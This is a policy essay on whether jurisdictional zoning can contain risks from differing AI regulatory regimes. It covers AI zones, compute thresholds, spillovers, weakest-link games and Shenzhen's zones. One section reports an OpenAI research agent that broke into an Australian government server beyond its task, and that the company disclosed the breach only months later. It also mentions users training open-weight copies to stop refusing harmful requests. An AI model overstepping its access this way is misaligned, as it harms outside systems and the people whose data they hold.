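# Can Jurisdictional Zoning Contain the Risks of Differing Advanced AI Regimes?

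## What is jurisdictional zoning, and where do AI rules already differ by place?

Jurisdictional zoning means deliberately applying different rules to the same activity in different territories. The name comes from town planning, where a council can put foundries by the railway, away from houses, without deciding whether foundries are a good thing. National governments do something similar with tariffs, company law, gambling and, lately, artificial intelligence.

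This assumes that the smoke stays mostly in the foundry district. If it does, people who disagree about a risk can each live under the rule they prefer, and everyone else can watch the results. If the smoke drifts, the place with the loosest rules has in effect chosen for its neighbours too. Economists use the term "spillover" for a cost or benefit that falls outside the jurisdiction whose rules allowed it. We can't assume that the spillovers from advanced AI are small.

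### The forms zoning takes

The most familiar form of jurisdictional zoning is the special economic zone, a bounded area inside a country with its own tax, customs or business rules. China opened Shenzhen to foreign investors on these terms in 1980, when most of the country's economy was still centrally planned. A free trade zone is narrower in scope. Goods can enter it without the usual import duties and with fewer customs checks. Traders in Panama's Colón Free Zone bring in goods, repack them and ship them to the rest of Latin America without paying Panamanian duty. A charter city is a more ambitious project, in which a new settlement gets wide powers to set its own commercial law and regulation. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known attempt. In each case, a national government delegates some of its power and can, at least in principle, take it back.

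A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product for a limited time under relaxed rules and a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016 for companies with new financial products. A sandbox is defined by the firms in it rather than by a geographic area, but it still counts as zoning because the permission applies only within the regulator's jurisdiction.

When states in a federation set different laws, they can create zones that nobody designed. Nevada legalised casino gambling in 1931, and Californians have been driving over the state line to gamble ever since. Countries do the same on a larger scale. Germany shut its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, while France kept its own running, including the one at Cattenom, close to the German border. Germans therefore still face some of the risk from nuclear reactors, even though their own no longer supply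 electricity.

Offshore jurisdictions sell legal registration or light rules to people and firms whose business is mostly elsewhere. A shipowner in Athens can register a tanker in Liberia even if the tanker never calls there, an arrangement called a flag of convenience. Unlike Shenzhen, which attracted factories, the Liberian registry attracts only paperwork, and any oil the tanker spills would be spilled elsewhere. Both kinds of jurisdiction can serve regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity, or only its legal home, to escape stricter rules. But factories are easier for a government to inspect because it knows where they are.

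### Two different things called "AI zones"

Newspapers and ministers use "AI zone" for two policies that have little to do with each other. An infrastructure zone speeds up land, power and permits for data centres and chip plants. A rule zone relaxes the rules on what AI may do, or on who may use it for what. A data centre in a pure infrastructure zone runs under exactly the same AI law as one down the road, so it raises questions about water and the electricity grid but doesn't test a different AI regime at all. (A regime here means the rules on an activity in one jurisdiction together with how officials enforce them.)

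Britain's AI Growth Zones are infrastructure zones. The government designates sites for data centres and helps them get planning permission and grid connections. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) describes a Scottish zone only in terms of investment and more than 3,400 jobs. MLex's *UK's sovereign AI ambitions rest on foreign investment, not low regulation* calls the growth zones "low-regulation", which confuses them with zones that have looser rules.

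Designation may not add much even to the infrastructure. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) examines the zone that the government announced in North East England in September 2025 with a headline figure of up to £20 billion. Ten large data centres there already had planning permission six months before the announcement, and no more were planned. A freedom of information request showed that the £20 billion was the technology department's estimate of the further investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, not money that anyone had committed. EuropeanPowell is a critic of the programme and this is one zone out of several, but the explanation of the figure came from the department.

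Utah runs a rule zone under its AI Policy Act of March 2024, which set up an Office of AI Policy that can waive named laws for a named company for a limited time through a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) describes the agreement with Doctronic, a company whose software reviews requests for prescription refills. Utah law ordinarily requires a doctor to issue a prescription. The state agreed not to enforce its professional licensing rules against Doctronic for one year, so the software can decide on renewals for 192 low-risk drugs. Patients still need a doctor for a new prescription. The agreement waives no other laws, so those on health privacy and cybersecurity still apply.

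In October 2025, the British government proposed a similar scheme called AI Growth Labs, in which regulators would temporarily suspend or adjust particular rules for supervised trials. "Freedom cities", an idea Donald Trump floated as a candidate in 2023, would go much further by waiving many laws at once for anyone inside their boundaries, whereas Utah waives one law for one firm. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the idea, thinks such areas would scale better than Utah's firm-by-firm waivers. It also concedes that they could invite arbitrage and a race to the bottom, in which jurisdictions competing to attract or keep business weaken their rules in turn, below the level each would otherwise choose.

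South Korea's planned zone law would combine exemptions from regulation with faster building. 이 (2026), in *AI 시대 성장 해법은 메가특구"… 규제혁신 필요성 한목소리*, reported that speakers at a Seoul forum on 2 July wanted the government to build the zones around exemptions, and that a business leader called for "laboratories" where companies could try things out. In August 2026 Anadolu Ajansı, citing the Korean agency Yonhap, reported that a senior presidential official had described special areas for AI investment projects, with faster permits, faster environmental reviews, and quick connections to power and water. The bill reached the National Assembly in October. According to 김 (2026), in *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다*, it would let local governments and companies choose from more than 320 exemptions, many of them about permits and building density. They could ask the government to suspend or loosen any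 other rule for a set period. The bill would also speed up admission to sandboxes. Officials could not say how many of the 320 exemptions were new.

The bill is meant to draw high-tech investment to places outside the capital region, according to The Korea Herald's *Tax credits for strategic product manufacturers, legal framework for mega-regional industrial zones* (2026). The loudest dispute so far has been over working hours, not AI safety. Jung (2026), in *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions*, reports that the union is angry about a provision that would let well-paid researchers agree to work beyond the 52-hour weekly limit, and that the ruling party has promised to submit a second version without the labour exemptions. None of this is law yet. On 27 November 2026, 정 (2026) reported in *1600조 투자 풀어줄 법, 150일째 심사 첫발도 못 뗐다* that the National Assembly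 had still not begun its review.

If the bill passes as drafted, whether a Korean zone is a rule zone for AI will depend on which suspensions companies request and receive, not on the zone's label.

### Weights, open weights and compute thresholds

Rules on powerful AI rely on a few technical ideas. Developers train a model by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's output is good enough. Nearly all the expense of making a model goes into finding these weights, but the finished weights are just a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

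An advanced AI model's weights can fit on a portable hard drive. Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, comes in a version with 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes. Transferring them takes about eleven minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, such as a university or data centre has.

Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. This lets them refuse a customer, watch for misuse, fix a fault or shut the model down, and a regulator knows whom to fine. Llama 3.1 is instead an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and run it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A user with moderate skill can also train a copy further, and a common reason to do so is to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

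A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on how many calculations a developer used to train a model. A standard rule of thumb puts the number at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so C is about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, above 10^25 operations. California's frontier law, Senate Bill 53, starts at 10^26. So a model of this size falls inside the stricter tier of one regime and wholly outside the other, though not one of its weights changes on the way across the Atlantic.

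Regulators like to use compute as a proxy for danger because a developer can calculate it before anyone runs the model, whereas there is no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation, so a fixed compute threshold will over time miss more of the models it was meant to catch.

### AI regimes in December 2026

The EU has the broadest statute, the AI Act, which it published in July 2024 and which sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The ninth ban, which takes effect this December, covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The next tier covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, and the EU has delayed the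 rules for these. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave final approval to a set of amendments in late June. The rules will now apply to most high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

The delay happened partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for writing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to comply. By October 2026 they had published one. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that the EU mainly gained time. The separate chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, though fines under it only became possible a year later. Every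 member state should also have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2027, which will create smaller regulatory zones within the EU.

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, the most capable AI models, but some states have passed their own laws. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, ties its duties to catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, and New York's governor signed a comparable law in December 2025. For much of 2026, Congress debated whether to let state laws continue to differ. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June proposal to override state AI laws for three years. July's FRONTIER Act aimed to replace the patchwork with uniform national standards, according to a summary relayed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for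 advanced AI* (2026).

By December, none of the three main federal AI bills under discussion would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest, with no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government cap how fast capabilities grow, but most of it would take 18 months to start. Meanwhile, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.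 American developers therefore already face a kind of federal regime, but it rests on executive pressure and the next administration could drop it.

China mainly regulates AI services offered inside the country. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public there have had to follow content rules, and those whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025, someone who runs a copy in Brazil has none of these duties. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, with labelling rules, duties for "high-impact" uses, and a grace period of at least a year before fines. The zone bill would build on this law.

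Most other governments have written a good deal about general-purpose AI but made little of it compulsory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen address at least three of the four areas it covers (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions address uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so in practice enforcement begins only after someone has misused the system.

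It is also unclear how much these differences in rules change the product itself. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that a company can sell the identical model everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents, because the expensive part, training, is already done. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market costs more than following the code everywhere. The second view seems more plausible for the few largest models, where a safety measure can mean changing the weights. For all other models, companies may well be selling the same software under strict and permissive regimes, with different paperwork.

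### The containment question

The countries in that study are affected by decisions that a handful of companies make in the United States and China, but they can neither license nor tax those companies. Their situation illustrates the containment problem, which at its simplest is the question of when one place can accept a risk without imposing it on others.

Some notation helps. Let B be what a place gains by allowing an activity, H_in the expected harm to its own people, and H_out the expected harm to everyone else. (Expected harm is the size of the harm times its probability.) A government that looks after only its own voters will allow the activity when

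B > H_in

while someone who counted everybody would allow it only when

B > H_in + H_out

with any benefits to outsiders added on the left. The two tests agree if H_out is close to zero, which is what people usually mean by containment. They also agree if outsiders can make the place, or the firm, pay for H_out, because the cost then turns up in the local sum. Any measure that does one or the other is a spillover control. Take invented numbers: a gain of 10, a local harm of 2 and a harm abroad of 30. The place goes ahead, sensibly by its own lights, and the world is 22 worse off.

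Compensation is hard to guarantee when the harm is rare and enormous. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster has an expected cost of $100 million, which a large AI company could pay without much trouble. But if the disaster happened, hardly any company or small country could pay the full trillion, so a promise to compensate would usually cover only part of the damage.

A place "accepts" a risk through whoever decides on its behalf, and that can be a narrow group. Stopping a harm at the border does not protect the people inside who had no say. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* criticises the British government for pressing on with its growth zones without a national public consultation. EuropeanPowell, who advised on that work, notes that businesses made up 79.3 percent of the organisations in ministers' meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026.

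A jurisdiction can keep choosing whether to accept a risk only if it can reverse its earlier decisions. Utah can let its agreement with Doctronic lapse, and the software will then have to stop renewing prescriptions. A country that lets a developer publish a model's weights can withdraw permission the next day, but people in other countries will already have copies.

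## Which AI risks stay inside the jurisdiction that accepts them?

Published weights are an extreme case of AI risk crossing borders. Most other AI harms spread less easily, and some hardly spread at all. A government deciding which risks are its own to take has to ask, for each kind of harm, who would bear the loss and whether anyone could undo it.

| How the harm travels | Example | Who bears the loss | Can anyone undo it? |
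|---|---|---|---|
| It stays where it happens | A self-driving test car hits a cyclist | People on local roads | Not the injury, but officials can stop the trial the same day |
| It reaches local users of a service | Software renews a prescription it should have refused | Local patients | Often, if someone notices early |
| It goes out with a service sold abroad | A customer uses a model to write scam emails | Strangers in any country | The company can cut the customer off, but victims may not get their money back |
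| An agent acts on a foreign system | The agent breaks into a government server | The server's owner and the people whose data it holds | The owner can repair the server but can't recall copied data |
| Someone copies or publishes weights | A user removes the model's safeguards and runs it privately | Anyone | No |
| It has no border | An engineered pathogen, or an AI system that its developers can no longer control | Everyone | Probably not |

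Zoning suits the first two rows. The people who might get hurt live under the government that gave permission, so they can complain to it, sue in its courts and vote it out. If Doctronic's software makes a mistake, the patient and the office that can end the agreement are both in Utah. The expected harm to outsiders is close to zero. Other places may later buy the same car or software, but they can check the local record first and refuse.

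In the third row, the harm spreads abroad, but the power to shut off the model stays in the home country. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that people anywhere can use many AI models online, and that propaganda or "spear phishing" (scam messages tailored to one recipient) can target people in any country. The company can limit the damage by cutting off the scammer's access, but the victim's government has to persuade a foreign company or regulator to act.

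Banning open weights doesn't eliminate the risk in the fifth row, because thieves can copy weights that a company meant to keep private. Trager and colleagues note that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so whoever gets a copy can use it without data centres on the developer's scale. A jurisdiction with lax computer security rules can therefore export weights unintentionally. In the last row, someone could design a pathogen in one country and release it in another, whose rules would not have applied to the design work.

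### The Australian Medicare breach

The fourth row now has a real example. In June 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was using an internal agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, using the web and other software) to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

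OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reported a similar account from the company, that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and file names, while investigators were still working out how far it had got. Most of what the public knows about the damage therefore comes from the company responsible for it, though the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has also called the direct implications minor.

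The Australian government learned of the breach almost three months after it happened. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived.

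A spillover control that makes the responsible firm pay can't work until the victim knows about the harm. A rule on AI products sold in Australia might not have helped either, because the agent was an internal system that OpenAI wasn't selling to anyone. Australians had no say in how OpenAI tested it.

The government has responded by trying to get that say. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese calls the incident "completely unacceptable" and announces a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly or for refusing independent checks of their models. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* by the prime minister's department, PM&C. One is that agencies consider reforming the criminal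 law. A suggested "failure to prevent" offence would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct that the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to stop. When asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, Albanese didn't answer directly. How much these measures affect a company in San Francisco will depend on what it has to lose in Australia.

Spillovers of this kind can also happen without a misbehaving agent. Information Age also notes that several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs in October after researchers in other countries, who were trying to help, used AI to find holes in a popular programming language.

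### One loose jurisdiction among twenty

For the harms in the last row, a small calculation shows how much one jurisdiction can matter. Suppose that twenty jurisdictions each run a 0.1 percent chance per year of an accident that harms everyone. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the real ones.) The chance of at least one accident in a year is one minus the chance of none:

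1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2.0%

Now let one of the twenty loosen its rules until its own chance is 2 percent:

1 − (0.999^19 × 0.98) ≈ 3.8%

Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident rises from about 18 percent to about 32 percent. The permissive jurisdiction now produces slightly more risk than the other nineteen combined. Even if those nineteen gave up AI entirely, the ten-year figure would fall only to about 18 percent, the same as when all twenty were careful. If the harm falls evenly on twenty equal populations, the permissive jurisdiction bears a twentieth of the harm it causes while keeping whatever it gains locally.

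These calculations assume that accidents are independent, so that an accident in one place or year doesn't change the chance of one in another. This is doubtful, because other governments would presumably tighten their rules after one bad accident. And if all twenty jurisdictions use the same model with the same hidden flaw, their accidents will tend to happen together. In the extreme case where accidents overlap as much as possible, the yearly chance of at least one is 0.1 percent for twenty careful jurisdictions, and 2 percent once one of them loosens its rules. Correlation of this kind therefore lowers the total risk but makes the permissive jurisdiction responsible for nearly all of it.

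Economists call protection that depends on the least careful participant a "weakest-link" public good. Jack Hirshleifer introduced the idea in 1983 with an imaginary low-lying island, Anarchia, where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so

G = min(g_1, g_2, …, g_n)

where g_i is the height of resident i's dyke and G is the protection that everybody gets. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, sets out a two-person version before criticising the theory. Contributing costs each person 1, and each receives 2 if both contribute. If both do, each comes out 1 ahead. If only one does, that person loses 1 and the other gets nothing.

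This is more hopeful than it looks, because a shirker on Anarchia gets flooded too, whereas with most public goods a shirker can benefit from the efforts of others. Everyone wants to match the others' efforts, and the only difficulty is trusting them to do the same. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) found that players behaved much as the theory predicts when they moved in turn, but made only partial progress towards the ideal when they all chose at once.

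Later experiments have had worse results. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) describes a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7, representing a country's effort to control a virus. If everyone picks 7, each earns 130. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 earns 10, and a player who picks 1 earns 70 whatever the others do. Nobody has any reason to want a low result, yet over repeated rounds the lowest number quickly falls close to 1 and the average drops below 2.

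Caparrós and Finus explain this by the possibility of mistakes. If there are eight players and each of your seven partners has a 10 percent chance of picking 1 by mistake, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^7, or about 48 percent. Picking 7 then earns you about 67 on average, while picking 1 always earns 70, so it's sensible to give up on safety when you expect someone else to undermine it.

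Real countries also want different amounts of safety, which the simple game leaves out. Nobody can force a country above the level it would choose for itself, so the least worried country sets the ceiling. In a more formal paper, *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (2020), Caparrós and Finus find that agreements among unequal countries fail unless some of them pay others to do more. That is a different remedy from persuading everyone that the danger is real. (A jurisdiction may also lower its standards on purpose to attract business, which is a separate problem.)

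Brooks's more basic objection is that a worried resident of Anarchia can build a dyke around their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. Their protection then no longer depends on the lowest dyke. On a square island with two residents, this takes five lengths of dyke instead of four, which is wasteful but works. A country can similarly protect its own computers from agents operating abroad. Services Australia could have found and fixed the flaw in its portal whatever rules applied in California. Border closures and stockpiles protect a country much less well from a pathogen, and it's hard to say how a country could protect itself from an AI system that escaped human control.

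The calculation with twenty jurisdictions isn't a pure weakest-link case either, where the loosest jurisdiction sets the level of safety for everyone. If it were, the world would be as unsafe as if all twenty ran a 2 percent chance, and the yearly total would be about 33 percent. It is 3.8 percent because the other nineteen's care still lowers the risk. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, uses the term "weaker link" for goods like this, where effort above the minimum still helps, though by less and less. Being careful is therefore worthwhile even next to a careless neighbour, though it can't cancel the risk the neighbour adds.

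### The most optimistic government decides

A permissive jurisdiction can impose risks on others even if it is careful and counts their losses as well as its own. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which everyone wants what is best for all and any one member can act alone. In one example, twenty nations could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that it's a bad idea, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, so it sprays, and the temperature drops for all of them.

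Their model says that an initiative has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each of N agents makes an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no bigger than x, the chance that a given agent wrongly approves a harmful initiative is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

and the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

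Suppose the true value of an action is −1 and the errors in agents' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then mistakenly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50 percent with four agents and about 97 percent with twenty. No agent is biased, and their average estimate is about right, but whether anyone goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

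Of the twenty jurisdictions, the one that allows a dangerous activity is therefore the one that thinks the danger is smallest, so it is more likely than the others to have underestimated it. The 2 percent jurisdiction in the earlier example may sincerely believe that its figure is 0.1 percent. Bostrom and colleagues observe that national law doesn't solve this, because if everyone obeys their own government, the same problem arises among nations and the most optimistic one gives permission.

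They suggest that those who could act share their evidence, raise their own threshold for acting, or defer to the group. In one version of the model, one of four agents in the same position should act only when the estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. A majority vote also works well. American microbiologists did something like this in mid-1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced from different sources) until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

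Requiring everyone's consent is not a solution, because if any member can block an initiative, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and the group will reject too many good ideas. The UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution, has this problem. A treaty that let every signatory veto a new AI system would have it too.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions already deal with the curse in most areas. For example, a chemist who finds a promising but possibly toxic molecule should usually pass it on, because drug testing exists to catch the bad ones. Society also needs entrepreneurs to try things that most people expect to fail. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and names future AI as a case that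 combines all three. Ten years later that still looks about right, because so few governments require evaluations of general-purpose models that there is usually no equivalent of the drug trial to catch an optimist's mistake.

The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that people acting alone have mostly done good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done badly if people had always followed it. But they add that the successes may be easier to remember, and that strong pressure to conform in the past may have made extra defiance useful.

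But the examples don't transfer well to AI. If Semmelweis had been wrong, some doctors would have wasted time washing their hands, and they could have stopped. One commenter on the essay makes roughly this point, saying that acting alone is good "until it suddenly isn't" and that technology now allows irreversible mistakes. Another says the model doesn't apply when people disagree about values and not just facts. This is true, but dropping the assumption of shared values makes the problem worse, because governments that care mainly about their own voters are more likely to permit a risk to outsiders than the well-meaning agents in the model are.

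### When one shared rule is the greater danger

The case for a single rule is weakened by the fact that a mistake in it would apply everywhere at once. Suppose any given rule has a 10 percent chance of being badly mistaken, and a mistaken rule always leads to the harm it should have prevented. The world can either adopt one shared rule or let twenty jurisdictions write their own, with independent errors.

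| | One shared rule | Twenty separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake harms only the jurisdiction that made it | 10% chance that all twenty suffer together | Two suffer on average, and the chance that more than half do is below one in a million |
| Any mistake harms everyone | 10% chance that everyone suffers | 88% chance that everyone suffers |

In the top row, an average of two jurisdictions suffer whether they share one rule or set their own, because diversity doesn't improve regulators' judgment. But diversity leaves about eighteen jurisdictions unharmed, which can send help and whose rules the others can copy. It also protects against rules that are too strict. If a shared rule wrongly bans a useful diagnostic tool, every patient goes without it, and no jurisdiction can show that it works.

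The top row fits test cars and services for local users, and the bottom row fits pathogens, loss of control and, for the most dangerous models, published weights. Services sold abroad and agents that act on foreign systems fall in between. They can hurt people in many countries, but a company can shut them down and the victims can partly defend themselves, so the harm depends largely on how quickly someone notices. OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach, and the Australian government took three months to hear about it.

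Twenty separate rulebooks may also offer less diversity than the table implies. Governments copy each other's laws, and their citizens mostly use models from the same few companies. If a widely used model has a flaw that no regulator knows to look for, it can fail in all twenty jurisdictions at once. Real diversity would require different models, or at least different ways of testing them.

Disagreement between governments can still help with the harms in the bottom row if the governments pool their judgements before any of them acts. Bostrom and colleagues cite Condorcet's theorem that a group's overall judgement becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that members' errors are independent and each member does better than chance. The most optimistic judgement in the group, however, becomes less reliable. A commenter on the forum essay summarises the advice as thinking unilaterally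 but acting multilaterally.

Trager and colleagues propose a similar division, in which countries share minimum standards for threats to public safety but continue to differ on matters such as privacy. But a general-purpose model doesn't belong to one row. The same weights can help a local clinic, write scam emails for a customer abroad and run an agent that breaks into a server. Sorting by task isn't reliable either. OpenAI's agent had been asked to research medical spending, a task nobody would have classed as a risk to a foreign government's computers.

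## What have special economic zones taught governments about new rules?

When nobody can say in advance which activities are safe, a government can try new rules in one small zone. It lifts the ordinary rules there, compares the results with those elsewhere, and then extends the new rules or drops them. Confining the trial to the zone also limits the damage if the new rules are bad.

Most special economic zones were meant to attract export factories by sparing them tariffs and paperwork. The first modern one opened beside Shannon airport in Ireland in 1959, according to *It Is Time to Do Away with Special Economic Zones* (Yusuf, 2023). By 1980 more than 80 countries had them. *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* (Alder, Shao and Zilibotti, 2013) explains that China's zones were also meant for testing rules that the rest of the country might adopt.

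### Shenzhen

In 1980 China's leaders created zones in Shenzhen, Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen, four cities on the south-eastern coast. Alder and colleagues describe this as a compromise. Deng Xiaoping and other reformers wanted foreign investment, while conservatives in the Communist Party thought that renting land to foreign companies and letting them use cheap Chinese labour would be selling out the country. With zones, the reformers could start without first winning the argument nationally. They chose sites far from Beijing, so that local officials would meet less resistance, and close to Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, where many local families had relatives and business contacts.

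A foreign firm in a zone paid no tax for two years, 7.5 percent for the next three, and 15 percent after that. Outside the zones, foreign firms paid 33 percent and state-owned firms 55 percent. The zones also had looser rules on foreign currency and land use, and local officials had considerable freedom to create more such rules.

Some rules first tried in the zones later spread. State workers elsewhere in China had jobs for life, the "iron rice bowl". In August 1983 Shenzhen became the first Chinese city to introduce labour contracts that let managers dismiss people for poor work, according to Shenzhen Noted's *what has shenzhen's significance been in post mao china?* (2012). The authorities considered such a labour market illegal elsewhere. But two years later, the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Bulletin Number Five 1985* (1985) reported that contract labour had reached many parts of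 the country. It credited the contracts with better productivity and discipline, which are employers' criteria.

In the late 1980s Shenzhen borrowed from Hong Kong the practice of selling the right to use land for a fixed period while the state kept ownership. According to Our China Story, the state could sell these rights by agreement, tender or auction, and buyers could then transfer, lease or mortgage them. China amended its constitution in 1988 to allow such transfers, and sales of these rights later became a major source of income for local governments.

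It is much harder to say how far the rules explain Shenzhen's growth. The local economy grew by 54 percent a year between 1980 and 1984, and fDi Intelligence's *China's special economic zones* gives an average of 27 percent for 1980 to 2005. But Shenzhen also had Hong Kong next door, and capital, factories and skilled people came over the border as soon as the rules allowed. The Hinrich Foundation reports that the central government supplied only 1.4 percent of the money for Shenzhen's physical development in the 1980s and local government 13.1 percent, with much of the rest coming from foreign investors, mainly in Hong Kong. Yusuf cites an estimate of $8 billion for infrastructure and says that the city took more than ten years to get going properly. (Growth of 54 percent is easier when there is little to start with.)

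Yusuf also objects to the popular story that a zone turned a fishing village into a metropolis. About 300,000 people lived in the Shenzhen area in 1979, among farms, fish ponds and long-established towns. Tax rates are the easiest part of Shenzhen to copy, and a government that applies them to an empty stretch of coast still lacks the people and towns that Shenzhen started with.

### What zones added to growth

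Alder and colleagues tried to separate the effect of zones from everything else that was happening in China. They used data on 276 cities from 1988 to 2010 and compared cities before and after they got a zone with other cities in the same province over the same years. In its simplest form, this "difference-in-differences" method calculates

effect = (Y_zone,after − Y_zone,before) − (Y_other,after − Y_other,before)

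where Y is the logarithm of a city's GDP. The second bracket removes whatever growth the city would probably have had anyway.

A zone raised a city's GDP by about 20 percent over roughly ten years, but did not permanently increase its growth rate. For a city whose economy was already growing by 10 percent a year, that is roughly a two-year head start. This is a good gain from a change of legal status, but it does not match the growth of Shenzhen, whose own zone was already eight years old when the data begin.

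The government may have given zones to cities that were about to do well, so Alder and colleagues repeated the analysis for inland provinces, where the zones mostly went to provincial capitals as a matter of routine. The effect held up. They also found no unusual growth in the years just before a city got its zone. Because local officials might exaggerate GDP, they also checked electricity use and satellite measurements of light at night, and both rose too.

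Most of the gain came from investment in buildings and equipment. Productivity rose in the full sample, but among inland cities the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. It's also unclear how much of the investment was new to China. Areas next to the zones gained, but Alder and colleagues couldn't rule out losses further away. The result applies to zones that the national government approved. When they added zones that provinces had set up, the average effect was no longer statistically significant, so calling a place a zone may have little effect by itself.

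Outside China the results are less encouraging. Few zones publish comparable figures, so the World Bank's *Special Economic Zones* (2017) used night lights to estimate the growth of 346 zones in 22 countries, mostly emerging economies, from 2007 to 2012. Most grew about as fast as the country around them, and the successful ones tended to slow down after their early years. Tax breaks and independent regulators made little difference. Large zones did better than small ones, and low-tech zones better than high-tech ones. The sample leaves out zones that never took off, so the full record is probably worse.

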